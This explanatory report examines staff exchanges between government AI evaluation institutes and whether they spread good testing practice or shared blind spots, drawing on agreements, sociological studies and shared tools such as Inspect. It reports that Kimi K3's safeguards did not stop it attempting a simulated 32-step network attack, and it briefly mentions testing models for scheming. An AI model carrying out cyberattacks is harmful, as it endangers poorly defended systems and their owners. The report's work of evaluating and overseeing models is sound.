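# Staff exchanges between government AI evaluators: shared good practice or shared blind spots?

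## What staff exchanges between government AI evaluators exist?

Since late 2023, some governments have set up public institutes to test advanced AI models. The institutes look for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and for safeguards that fail to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Several of these institutes have agreed to consider staff exchanges, in which an expert from one institute works temporarily at another. Exchanges could spread good testing practice between countries, but they could equally spread bad habits, and institutes that all test in the same way may all overlook the same danger.

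### How a government evaluator tests a model

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested how well Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out cyberattacks. The test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten attempts Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once, while the strongest US models had averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack.

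These numbers depend on the testers' choices. The testers capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. They included no human defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. For the US models, they switched off some safeguards so that refusals would not hide what those models can do. Elicitation is evaluators' term for the prompting, tools and settings they use to bring out a model's abilities. Poor elicitation makes a dangerous model look weak, and the cap alone can have that effect. UK AISI reported in 2026 that a higher cap on computing changes how capable a model appears and how fast the whole field seems to advance.

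Convergence means that institutes' methods become more alike, whether or not the shared method is good. One example would be every institute adopting the same cap. A generous cap would give them comparable results from a sound test, but a cap that was too low would make them all underrate the same models at the same time, which is an example of correlated error. A monoculture is convergence so extensive that one flaw in a method makes most institutes fail together. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can ruin a whole region's crop if every field holds the same variety.

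### The institutes and their network

UK AISI is a directorate of the British government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and describes itself as the first state-backed organisation of its kind. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. It has £360 million in government funding and is larger and better funded than the American body, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). When the AI company Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and withheld it from the public, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing.

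That access depends on companies' goodwill. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. They also write that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help. Some similarities between the institutes may therefore date from their founding rather than from later staff exchanges.

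The American body has had three names. The US government announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in 2025. Its test of Kimi K3 appeared under that name in July 2026, but by October the body had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) uses the new name, as do the American authorities in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which shortens it to CAISSI. CAISI is more convenient here because most of the documents about exchanges predate the change.

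CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Department of Commerce. According to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CAISI in June 2025 to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards. It also works with experts from elsewhere in the US government. ExecutiveGov reported in May 2026 that CAISI's agreements with companies allow for tests in classified settings, and that evaluators from several agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

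This security work is part of the case for having state evaluators. UK AISI argued in October 2024 that state bodies can bring national security knowledge into their tests. But a host may be unable to share such knowledge with a foreign visitor who lacks the right clearance.

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AISI (2026) lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The Network began in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Hersey and Yoo (2025) reported that the UK institute became its coordinator when the name changed. Germany has its own institute but is not listed separately.

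### What counts as a staff exchange

People can move between two institutes in several ways, and the differences lie in whose instructions they follow and whether they go home afterwards.

An official on secondment takes a temporary post at a host body, works under its direction, and then returns to the home employer. A liaison officer may also have a desk at the host body but still works for the home institute, passing questions and answers between the two. Members of a joint team work on one task while staying with their own employers, and they may never need to travel. The Kimi K3 evaluation was joint work of this kind, although the published account does not show how the two staffs divided it.

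Short visits last only days, as in July 2026, when Network members met in Seoul alongside a large machine learning conference, where they demonstrated tools and compared problems. Staff also move permanently through ordinary job changes. UK AISI reported in February 2024 that it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford. Those hires would not usually be called an exchange, though the recruits surely brought ways of working with them.

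Secondment differs from other staff moves because the official learns the host's routines by carrying them out, then takes that experience back to an institute with different routines. A liaison officer sees less of the daily work. When someone changes jobs permanently, the new employer gains their knowledge and the old one loses a member of staff. Governments that have written about "exchanges" between AI evaluators have seldom made clear which of these arrangements they mean.

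### What governments have promised

The British and American governments agreed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024 and published a summary of its key elements the next day. According to that summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intend to "explore personnel exchanges between their respective institutes". "Explore" is weaker than other verbs in the same list, since officials need only discuss an exchange to explore one. The institutes also intend to perform at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which an outsider can later check, and to develop a shared approach to evaluation, including infrastructure and processes. UK AISI used stronger words in its one-sentence description of the agreement on its website, writing that it would "enable expert talent transfers".

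Canada received a firmer promise the following month. In the Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK*, the two governments announced that they "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". This committed them to making secondments easier, but not to seconding anyone. Canada had yet to announce the details of its own institute, and the two governments still had to work towards a memorandum. They had more definite plans for computing, under which UK AISI would share its priority access to a British AI research computing facility with the Canadian institute for joint research.

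Britain and Australia signed a memorandum on 25 May 2026. The UK government wrote in its press release, *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*, that the memorandum would "open the door to staff exchanges between the two institutes" and so strengthen daily collaboration. That allows for exchanges without committing either side to any. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) doesn't mention exchanges. It lists three aims: sharing information and expertise, conducting joint research, and supporting the Network. Both documents are summaries, so the memorandum may contain a clause on staff that only the British side mentioned. Still, Australian officials would probably have listed exchanges if they had considered them central to the deal. They were also still setting up their institute and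 may have had few staff to send.

The *UK-Germany joint statement on advanced AI safety and security*, issued on 30 June 2026 and published in full by the German-British Chamber of Industry & Commerce, is the weakest of the group on staff exchanges. The two governments want to become more capable through "exchanges of knowledge and expertise", which they expect to come from new kinds of joint work between their teams. This could include secondments, but the governments don't promise any, and knowledge can also be shared by video call or document. They also intend to "align research priorities", which they could do without exchanging staff. Aligning priorities affects which dangers the institutes study, so even with different methods, both could miss a danger that neither had chosen to look for.

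Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes the two sides as "exploring staff exchanges and coordinated evaluation activities". The governments also plan regular exchanges on AI capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, but these are exchanges of information rather than staff. The language is more cautious than in May 2024, when the two governments said they would put measures in place. The announcement does not mention any secondments since then. The measures may never have been introduced, they may have gone unused, or there may have been a small programme that neither government thought worth publicising.

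None of the five texts gives a number of posts, a length of stay or a budget. The governments also don't say whether a visiting expert would run the host's tests, bring tests from home or review results. These details affect what an exchange would achieve, because an expert who spends six months learning the host's procedures is likely to come back with a different outlook from one whose job was to find faults in them.

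Britain is a party to all five agreements, though other pairs of institutes may have made arrangements without it. The United States, Canada, Australia and Germany are each linked to UK AISI, but none of the texts provides for an exchange between, say, Canada and Australia. If staff do move under these agreements, British methods, and any mistakes in them, are likely to spread furthest, because British experts would take them abroad and foreign guests would take them home.

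The same arrangement could also help catch mistakes. UK AISI would receive people from four countries, trained in different places, and any of them might notice a fault that its own staff had stopped seeing. Experts from well-established institutes would be more likely to do so, because they can compare UK AISI's methods with others that work. A recruit to an institute that is still taking shape has less to compare them with, and may well assume the host's way of testing is the standard one.

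The governments mostly present closeness as the goal. The British and American summary refers to "increasing alignment over time", and the Canadian and British ministers hoped in 2024 to promote alignment on AI safety. In 2026 Britain and Australia wanted to develop international best practice together. This makes sense because institutes with compatible methods can share work and compare results. But none of the five texts mentions keeping some methods separate so that one institute could check another's findings.

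### National experts at the EU AI Office

The European Union has a more definite scheme, in which member states send national experts on secondment to the EU AI Office. The office is the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. In May 2024 the Commission invited member states to put forward candidates for 20 posts there: six technology specialists, seven legal officers and seven policy specialists (Charalambous, 2024). Each secondment would last a year, and the Commission could extend it by up to four years. Candidates had to apply by 25 July 2024 through their country's permanent representation, in effect its embassy to the EU.

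The EU scheme specifies a number of posts, a term and a deadline, which the bilateral agreements do not. The bilateral agreements would have two institutes of equal standing lend each other staff while keeping their own tests. Under the EU scheme, many governments send staff to one central body, and the Commission offers nobody in return. The call went to national administrations in general, so the experts need not come from an AI evaluator. Only six of the 20 posts were for technology specialists, so most of the experts would probably have worked on law and policy rather than testing models.

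The scheme could still make national practices more alike. Experts who spend several years in Brussels and then return to institutes in Paris, Berlin or other capitals would all know the AI Office's approach from the inside. They would have seen a regulator with powers that UK AISI lacks. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, quoted Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, as saying that from August 2026 companies would have to grant access to models where necessary. Testers who can demand access may develop habits that would be of limited use to an institute that depends on companies' goodwill.

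It is unclear how many of the 20 posts the Commission filled. In a written reply to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen put the total staff at more than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. Her figures, as Pisonero Hernández reported them, do not separate seconded experts from permanent staff. If all 20 posts were filled, those seconded experts would make up about a seventh of the total.

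### Exchanges that have taken place

There is no report of a completed staff exchange in the five agreements or in UK AISI's own list of posts, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026. No entry in the list names an official from one government evaluator who went to work at another. The entries cover the American, Australian and German agreements, an earlier partnership with the French research institute Inria, and several joint tests with other institutes, beginning with an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024.

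In April 2024 the British and American institutes announced plans for both joint testing and personnel exchanges. Within nine months they had tested two models together and published accounts of both, but for the exchanges, UK AISI's list has only the original announcement. One likely reason is that joint tests are easier to arrange. Each side's staff can stay in their own offices, on their own payroll and under their own security rules, and the work ends with a result that both sides can publish.

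UK AISI also announced an office in San Francisco in 2024. The entry on UK AISI's list gives no purpose for the office, which could be for liaison with American officials, recruitment, or contact with nearby AI companies. Its staff work for UK AISI in a British office, which is not the same as a posting inside CAISI.

Exchanges may have happened without public notice. Lending one engineer for three months is minor news, and institutes that handle security matters may prefer not to name the people involved. Some visits may also have been described as something else, such as preparation for a joint test. But UK AISI does publish staff news, including the appointment of its chief technology officer and the number of researchers it has hired, and its chief scientist has written about why he joined. The renewal with Canada in October 2026 would have been a natural occasion to mention a successful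 secondment.

Official figures could settle much of this. Virkkunen released her staffing numbers because a member of parliament asked for them. Legislators in London, Ottawa or Canberra could likewise ask their governments how many AI evaluators have gone on secondment, to which institute and for how long. It would be just as useful to know what those officials did when they came back.

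## How can one visiting expert change an institute's methods?

There is no published account of a completed exchange between AI evaluators, so the best evidence on what a visitor might change comes from other laboratories and organisations. Physicists who visited one another passed on skills that nobody had managed to teach in writing. A visitor may also bring a different idea of what counts as proof, add to the pressure on a host to resemble its peers, or connect two groups that had little contact. Only some of these effects would make the host better at testing models.

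### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people have not put into words, or cannot, and pass on by working together. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) studied how it spread among laboratories building the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 he interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. But nobody he interviewed had built one from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried.

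The laboratories that succeeded in building the laser had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working one, or had hosted or sent staff. Of the twelve transfers of information that Collins traced, four involved someone moving for a fellowship, a student placement or a period of work. He also heard of two cases in which people failed after learning from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser. An AI evaluator who had read another institute's test manuals but never run its tests would probably have the same trouble teaching others to run them.

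Visits could also spread mistakes. One laboratory passed on the equations for the shape of its electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this advice found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that cooperation between the British laboratories could have saved about six months and £2,000. The scientists gave the advice in good faith, but they did not know which features of their own laser mattered. An experienced AI evaluator could teach a needless step in the same way.

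Scientists who build a laser can tell whether it works, but when an AI model scores badly on a test, evaluators may not know whether the model is weak or they failed to elicit its full abilities. A later case is closer to this problem because the scientists were measuring something and did not know the right answer.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) describes attempts to measure the quality factor of sapphire crystals, which is higher the more slowly their vibrations die away. For about 20 years a group at Moscow State University had reported quality factors of up to 400 million. Teams at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had tried to match them, but nobody outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million.

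In the summer of 1998 members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow scientist then spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The Moscow scientist left a crystal behind, and the Glasgow group spent three weeks trying twenty ways of suspending it, but never measured more than about 20 million. When they emailed him, he checked his records and told them the crystal was not as good as he had said. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a further week the group measured more than 100 million. One member later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present.

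The Glasgow scientists learned many small things from their visitor. He hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than they did, and used fine silk instead of steel piano wire. He greased the silk by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. He also spent half as long pumping out air before each trial run, so he could do more runs. Above all, they learned to be patient. They had tended to accept a value after getting it several times in one morning, but he would make tiny changes for days before he believed it.

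The Moscow group had already published some of this. Their book recommended a fatty film on the thread and included a drawing of a crystal on a very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a rough sketch. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience, where the expert does not realise the learner needs to be told something and the learner does not know to ask. Other useful habits pass from one person to another without either noticing.

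Elicitation probably involves similar problems. In the sapphire experiment, energy could leak away in many ways and make the reading too low, while few faults could make it too high. Poor elicitation likewise lowers an AI model's score. The likeness is only partial, because AI scores can also be too high, for instance if the model saw the answers during training. Still, a visitor who had seen a model do much better elsewhere would give the host a reason to keep trying.

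The host would have to trust that visitor. After a few days in Moscow, the Glasgow group came to believe the Russians' results because they were impressed by how carefully the Russians worked, though they had not yet seen any high readings. They kept that trust through months of failure, and it turned out to be justified. But Collins remarks that in a field like paranormal research, people would have taken the same run of failures almost as disproof. If the Moscow results had been wrong, the same trust would have kept Glasgow trying to reproduce a false result.

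Glasgow's success was also a limited check on Moscow's result, since it relied on a Moscow scientist and his methods. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had replicated the result independently, using tungsten wire. This was a stronger check because the Australian group was less likely to share Moscow's mistakes, and it shows that a visit is not always necessary. As a partial substitute for visits, Collins suggested that scientists could publish how many months and failed runs a measurement had taken. AI evaluators could similarly report how many prompts and settings they tried before reaching a model's best score.

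### What the host already knows

A visitor's effect also depends on the host. In the laser study, the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant expertise it already had. Management researchers call the ability to recognise and use outside knowledge "absorptive capacity", a term from Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal's 1990 work. Engineers who have run many tests can ask a visitor why a step is necessary and notice when the answer is poor. A new institute may have to follow every step, including those that do nothing.

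The newest institutes have the most to learn from a visiting expert and are the least able to judge the advice. It may make sense for them to do some testing of their own first, even if they do it badly, so that their staff have something to compare with the visitor's methods.

### Shared standards of proof

A visitor can also influence what colleagues accept as evidence. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on experts in international politics, used the term epistemic community for a network of professionals whom others recognise as experts on an issue and whose knowledge bears on policy. The members share four things:

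- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problems in their field
- criteria for deciding which knowledge is valid
- a common policy enterprise, meaning a set of practices directed at problems they want to solve

AI evaluators might all believe that governments should protect the public from dangerous models and that testing before release prevents harm. They might also agree on which test results show that a model is dangerous, and work together to get governments to act on those results. Using the same test would not be enough to make them an epistemic community. Haas noted that other specialist groups may share criteria of validity and a policy enterprise, but that an epistemic community also shares values and causal beliefs.

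In Haas's account, such a network gains influence when policymakers are uncertain. Faced with a complex technical problem, they may not know what is in their country's interest, let alone which policy would serve it. A crisis or shock often pushes them to ask for help. The experts explain causes and likely consequences, and rule out some options as unworkable before politicians choose. Experts who also take posts in ministries and international bodies can build their views into routine work, where those views may outlast the crisis.

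A secondment temporarily puts an expert in such a post. If Haas is right, a visiting evaluator would have the most influence just after an unpleasant surprise, such as a model doing something the host's tests had missed. The visitor would also have more influence at an institute without firm views.

Experts can gain influence in this way without being right. Cross (2013) argues in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that closely knit communities are more persuasive, partly because people tend to see experts who agree with each other as more legitimate. Working together abroad would probably bring evaluators closer. That could help them persuade a minister to take a real danger seriously, but it could also make each of them more reluctant to say that the test they all use is flawed.

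Critics doubt that expert networks influence governments as much as the theory suggests, partly because governments can pick the experts. Dunlop (2011), in *Epistemic Communities*, distinguishes communities that form in the research world from "governmental" ones, where officials choose the members to justify a decision they have already made. Haas accepted that leaders sometimes consult experts to legitimise a policy, and may blame them if it goes wrong, but he thought even these experts could steer policy in an unexpected direction. Such selection would make the effect of an exchange hard to judge. If an institute had already decided to adopt British methods and then invited a British expert, an outsider might wrongly conclude that the visitor had persuaded it.

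Researchers have also seldom tested the theory properly. Dunlop found 638 works that cited Haas's article, but says few identified a community by its four shared elements. She says authors more often used the term loosely for any group of expert advisers. She regards Haas's major study, on pollution control in the Mediterranean, as an extreme example of what experts can achieve.

Löblová (2018), in *Epistemic communities and experts in health policy-making*, studied experts who wanted governments to assess the costs and benefits of medical treatments systematically. In Poland, they ran workshops for officials, gained influence in the health ministry and convinced the minister. A similar group in the Czech Republic had the same goal but failed. Löblová points out that policymakers choose when, why and how to ask for expertise. A skilled visitor could therefore fail to change an AI institute's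 methods if its managers saw no need to change them.

### Pressure to look alike

Organisations can also come to resemble each other without learning anything useful. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (2000, first published in 1983) argues that once a set of organisations becomes a recognisable field, their efforts to change make them more similar. It calls this isomorphism and describes three pressures behind it. Coercive pressure comes from those an organisation depends on, such as its funders. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads organisations to copy their peers. Normative pressure comes from professional training and from staff who take the same ideas of good work from one employer to the next.

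*Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* (Harrison, 2024) recounts how the two sociologists saw these pressures at WNET, a public television station in New York. The station relied on government money, and large budget cuts gave it a reason not to upset its critics in Washington. Consultants advised it to replace its many small, autonomous departments with a more top-down structure, which would make it seem modern. The station came to resemble other broadcasters, whether or not its programmes improved.

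AI institutes face similar pressures. One that used a partner's computers, as Canada's institute could under the 2024 plan with Britain, might find it hard to reject that partner's test format. A new institute unsure how to test models might copy UK AISI simply because it is well known. Recruits from the same few companies and universities would bring similar habits, which is a normative pressure. A visiting expert would mainly add to that normative pressure, but one from a powerful partner could also add to the pressures to comply and to copy.

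If the visitor passes on tacit skill, as in Collins's studies, the host should get better results. If the host is only conforming, as this account describes, its methods should become more like the visitor's whether or not its results improve. The timing of a change would not show which had happened, because uncertain organisations are more likely both to seek expert advice and to copy others. Similar methods would not prove that the visitor had any effect either, since all three pressures can make organisations alike without an exchange.

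### Carrying ideas between groups

Visitors have more to offer where two institutes still differ. *Structural Holes and Good Ideas* (Burt, 2004) starts from the observation that people within a group think and behave more alike than people in different groups, so someone with contacts in several groups knows more ways of doing things. At the company Burt studied, managers whose contacts spanned the gaps between groups, which he calls structural holes, were more likely to put forward ideas, and senior managers were more likely to judge those ideas valuable. But the managers discussed their ideas within existing groups, so the groups stayed apart, and good ideas did not necessarily lead to action.

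For AI evaluators, this suggests sending people between institutes that work differently and rarely talk. It also means each successful exchange may leave the next visitor less to contribute. Researchers have studied this trade-off with formal models of networks.

Brokers also need people who are willing to talk. In the laser study, the British universities saw each other as competitors and shared little. Nobody reported being refused a visit, but some scientists answered questions without volunteering anything. One described telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". A government laboratory that Collins calls Grimbledon was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others, and it became the main source of help. UK AISI is similarly central to the agreements between governments, so an idea from Canberra might reach Ottawa only if someone in London thought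 it worth passing on.

### An invented example

The institutes, person and numbers in this example are made up. An institute called Belmont tests a model on 100 hacking tasks with default settings, which means a plain prompt, no extra tools and one attempt at each task. Its staff read the full log of every attempt and find that the model solved 20 tasks.

A second institute, Arden, gives the same model better tools and ten attempts at each task, and the model solves 55 tasks. Arden scores the solutions with a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's work, and does not read the logs. The judge fails any solution that uses an unusual method, including ten of the 55 correct ones, so Arden reports 45. Arden then sends Mira, its best elicitation specialist, to Belmont for six months.

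Suppose Mira teaches Belmont's staff as they work beside her, and they learn which tools to provide and when to keep trying. If they still read the logs, they find all 55 solutions, and the gap between their result and Arden's 45 exposes the fault in the judge model. But they now have 1,000 logs to read instead of 100, and Mira trusts the judge model, so Belmont may well adopt it too. It would then report 45, which is much closer to the truth than 20, but it would miss the same ten solutions as Arden. A minister who saw two institutes report 45 would probably take the match as confirmation.

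Suppose instead that Belmont has Mira follow its procedures. She learns to read logs, Belmont's score stays at 20, and its managers may wonder why they invited her. The benefit could come after she returns to Arden. If she reads some of Arden's logs and finds solutions that the judge model wrongly failed, Arden could correct its result from 45 to 55. That depends on whether she argues Belmont's side there, which is partly a question of loyalty, and on whether her colleagues listen.

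Her return also affects Belmont. If she set up every test herself, the score Belmont gets for the next model could fall back towards what default settings would produce. Staff who had practised with her would be more likely to keep the skill, though they would have to adapt it as models changed.

If Belmont hires her permanently, it keeps the skill and someone who can update it. Arden loses its best specialist, and nobody returns to tell it about Belmont's log reading, so the fault in Arden's judge model is likely to remain. Belmont would gain more than it would from a secondment, but the two institutes together might gain less.

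### Telling learning from conformity

If a host drops old methods after a visit instead of only adding new ones, that suggests it learned from its visitor. Inferior tests take time and money to run, so an institute that had learned better ones would have good reason to drop some of its own. One that mainly wanted to look up to date could add a fashionable test to its reports and change nothing else. But a host may also drop a method just to conform, as when Belmont stops reading logs because Arden doesn't read them. It matters most whether the host tried both methods on the same model before choosing. It would be a particularly good sign if the host had rejected part of what the visitor recommended.

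Changes at the visitor's home institute matter as well. If only the lesser-known institute adopts the other's ideas, reputation may be part of the reason, although the better-known institute may simply have been better at everything. The host's performance after the visitor has left is easier to interpret. The Glasgow scientist who repeated the sapphire measurement at Stanford without Russian help had clearly acquired the skill. An institute could check whether its own staff have learned a skill by having them test a new model on their own some months after the visit.

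Haas recommended comparing places where an expert community had been active with places where it had not, before and after its involvement. Governments could do this for exchanges by recording each institute's methods, and any changes it already planned, before choosing a visitor. If institutes without visitors then changed in the same way as the hosts, shared software or meetings of the Network would be a more likely cause than the visits. There are too few institutes for firm statistics, so a record of who proposed each change and why would also help.

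Even then, institutes could agree more and still be wrong. An outside body could test for this before and after an exchange by giving the institutes tasks whose answers it already knew. A host that had learned from the exchange would make fewer errors, while one that had merely conformed would get results closer to those of the visitor's institute without becoming more accurate. In the invented example, a few tasks that a model could solve only by an unusual route would be enough to show Arden and Belmont failing on the same ones.

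## How similar are government evaluators' methods already?

Government evaluators already resemble each other in ways that have little to do with staff exchanges. Several run the same free software, the ten members of the Network have agreed on written guidance, and the institutes compete for the same small group of specialists. They differ more in their legal powers and the dangers they look for.

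### Shared software

In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a framework for testing AI models, as open-source software that anyone can use or change for free. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts, which the software's guide, UK AISI's *Inspect*, explains with a test of whether a model can tell when someone holds a false belief. In this test, the dataset contains short stories in which people leave a room and others move objects, each with a question and the correct answer. The solver gives the model the question and prompts it to reason step by step, then criticise its own answer. The scorer uses a judge model to compare the final answer with the correct one. Inspect also saves a log of each run.

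Two institutes that both use Inspect could still have different questions, prompts and scoring, but the framework comes with ready-made parts that busy staff will often use. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the companion project Inspect Evals offers more than 200 evaluations ready to run on any model. Some similarity was intended, since JJ Allaire, who created Inspect, writes there that he wanted governments, researchers and AI companies to have a common technical foundation.

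METR, an American non-profit evaluator, has built its own testing platform on top of Inspect. Apollo Research, a London company that tests whether models scheme or deceive, dropped its in-house framework for Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives avoiding duplicated effort as one reason. UK AISI writes that "other government institutions" have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several national institutes use it, including the American one.

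The American evaluator CAISI (2026) used Inspect's built-in agent to run the multi-step tasks in its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The agent is the code that lets a model reason, use a tool, look at the result and continue. A flaw in that code, such as a token cap that is too low, could mislead every institute that relied on it.

CAISI still made many choices of its own, including its token limits. It notes that its scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' on SWE-Bench Verified, a public benchmark that compares models on a fixed set of software engineering tasks. CAISI thinks the gap probably comes from differences in prompts, agent code and token limits.

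The choice of benchmark made a bigger difference. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 74% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 81%. On PortBench, a software engineering test that CAISI built and has kept private, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. This may be because public tasks can end up in models' training data, or because PortBench tests a narrower skill, rewriting a program in a different programming language. Either way, institutes that relied only on public benchmarks would all have missed most of this gap.

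UK AISI went further in June 2026 and published its Engineering Playbook, which describes the equipment and working methods around Inspect in five layers:

- Evaluate: the testing framework itself
- Isolate: ways to run a model's code without letting it do damage
- Connect: a system for recording and paying for researchers' use of companies' models
- Run: the machines, data and computing that a researcher works with
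- Scale: supercomputers for hosting the largest openly available models

UK AISI suggests that other organisations could use the five layers as a pattern for "building their own AISI". Collins's physicists could not build a laser from written sources alone, but an institute that installs working code doesn't have to rebuild it from a description. A new institute could therefore resemble UK AISI quite closely without any visits, although its staff would still need practice in elicitation.

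Singapore has an alternative called Moonshot. The AI Verify Foundation's *Moonshot Primer* (2024) describes it as a toolkit that combines benchmarks with red-teaming, in which people or programs attack an application to find its weak points. Users can add their own test questions, for example about local culture. *Project Moonshot*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, lists developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems as its intended users. Moonshot therefore suits a company checking a customer service chatbot better than a government testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

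Moonshot is only partly independent of what others use. It includes tests from HELM and BIG-bench, two well-known public collections, and the foundation says this keeps it compatible with industry norms. An institute that chose Moonshot to differ from UK AISI could still end up running familiar public tests.

### What the Network agreed in February 2026

In December 2025 CAISI hosted Network members and companies in San Diego, alongside the machine learning conference NeurIPS. The Network published the results in February 2026 as UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Members agreed that evaluators should:

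- decide what an evaluation is for before running it
- explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work
- choose between measuring a model's best performance and its ordinary performance, and set up the test to match
- check the quality of results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are short
- describe each evaluation separately in their reports
- make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists
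- give uncertainty estimates and design tests with real-world use in mind
- consider how models perform in different languages and cultures

Most scientists would accept nearly all of this list, and two institutes could follow every point without sharing any tests. Agreement on such general points makes institutes' reports easier to compare, and it gives little reason to fear that one faulty test has spread to all ten members.

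The members had not settled whether an evaluation needs a risk model, meaning a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm. They also had not agreed on what to test first when money and time are limited, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a complete AI system rather than the model inside it.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises three members' own answers, published in July. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole systems in realistic conditions. Canada's argued for as much openness as possible while holding back sensitive material, such as test questions on biological weapons or methods of getting round safeguards. France's recommended asking which decision a result would change, then starting with light tests and testing more deeply only if something turns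 up. Each institute took a different question, so their answers don't show whether the three would agree.

### The July 2026 guidance

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, is much more specific. The Network wrote it mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning testers independent of the company that made the model, and expects many of them to be new to the work. It covers tests that somebody else has already designed and a computer can score.

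Evaluators should first write down why they are testing, then define the ability they want to measure, then check that the benchmark measures it. For comparability, the Network says every model should face the same scoring rules. It allows prompts and settings to differ between models if the aim is to find out the most each can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hold another back.

The Network's advice on elicitation warns against adjusting a prompt on the same questions used for the final score, which it calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the model does well on all 100 questions, the score will be too high because the prompt has been fitted to those questions. The Network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator might use three questions for a first look, 72 for adjusting the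 prompt and settings, and 25 for the final score. Nobody should look at the last 25 until the adjusting is over.

Evaluators should also keep full logs of the model doing the tasks and of any judge model scoring them, and record the exact model version, the company hosting it, the test code version and all settings. People should check a judge model's scores against their own on a representative sample. In the invented example of Arden and Belmont, that check would probably have exposed Arden's faulty judge if the sample had included some of the unusual solutions.

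The Network suggests that evaluators compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published evaluations and investigate any large difference. CAISI did something similar with DeepSeek V4 Pro when it reproduced the company's result on a public science test to rule out errors in its own set-up. This is a good way to catch bugs, but it could make evaluators less independent. An evaluator that investigates only surprising results will correct the errors that make its results differ from others' and keep the errors it shares with them.

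Evaluators still decide which benchmarks to use, how many attempts to allow, how long the model may reason, whether to switch off safeguards, and how to combine the scores. The Network asks only that they record and justify most of these choices. Two institutes could follow the guidance carefully and report quite different numbers for the same model, but a reader of their logs should be able to find out why.

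The guidance also leaves out much of what governments care about most, including red-teaming, human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people carry out a task, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. It refers readers to other sources for most of what it doesn't cover on testing agents, so it is only partly useful for tests like the 32-step network attack in the Kimi K3 evaluation. Members plan to work on agents next. So far, the institutes have documented the most agreement on the tests that are easiest to automate.

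### The debt to American guidance

In January 2026 CAISI published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, for comment. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes it as voluntary guidance that draws on work with leading American AI organisations. The guide has three parts, which cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, running evaluations, and analysing and reporting results. The Network's document follows the first two parts closely and refers readers to the American draft in every main section, but it does not cover how to interpret results.

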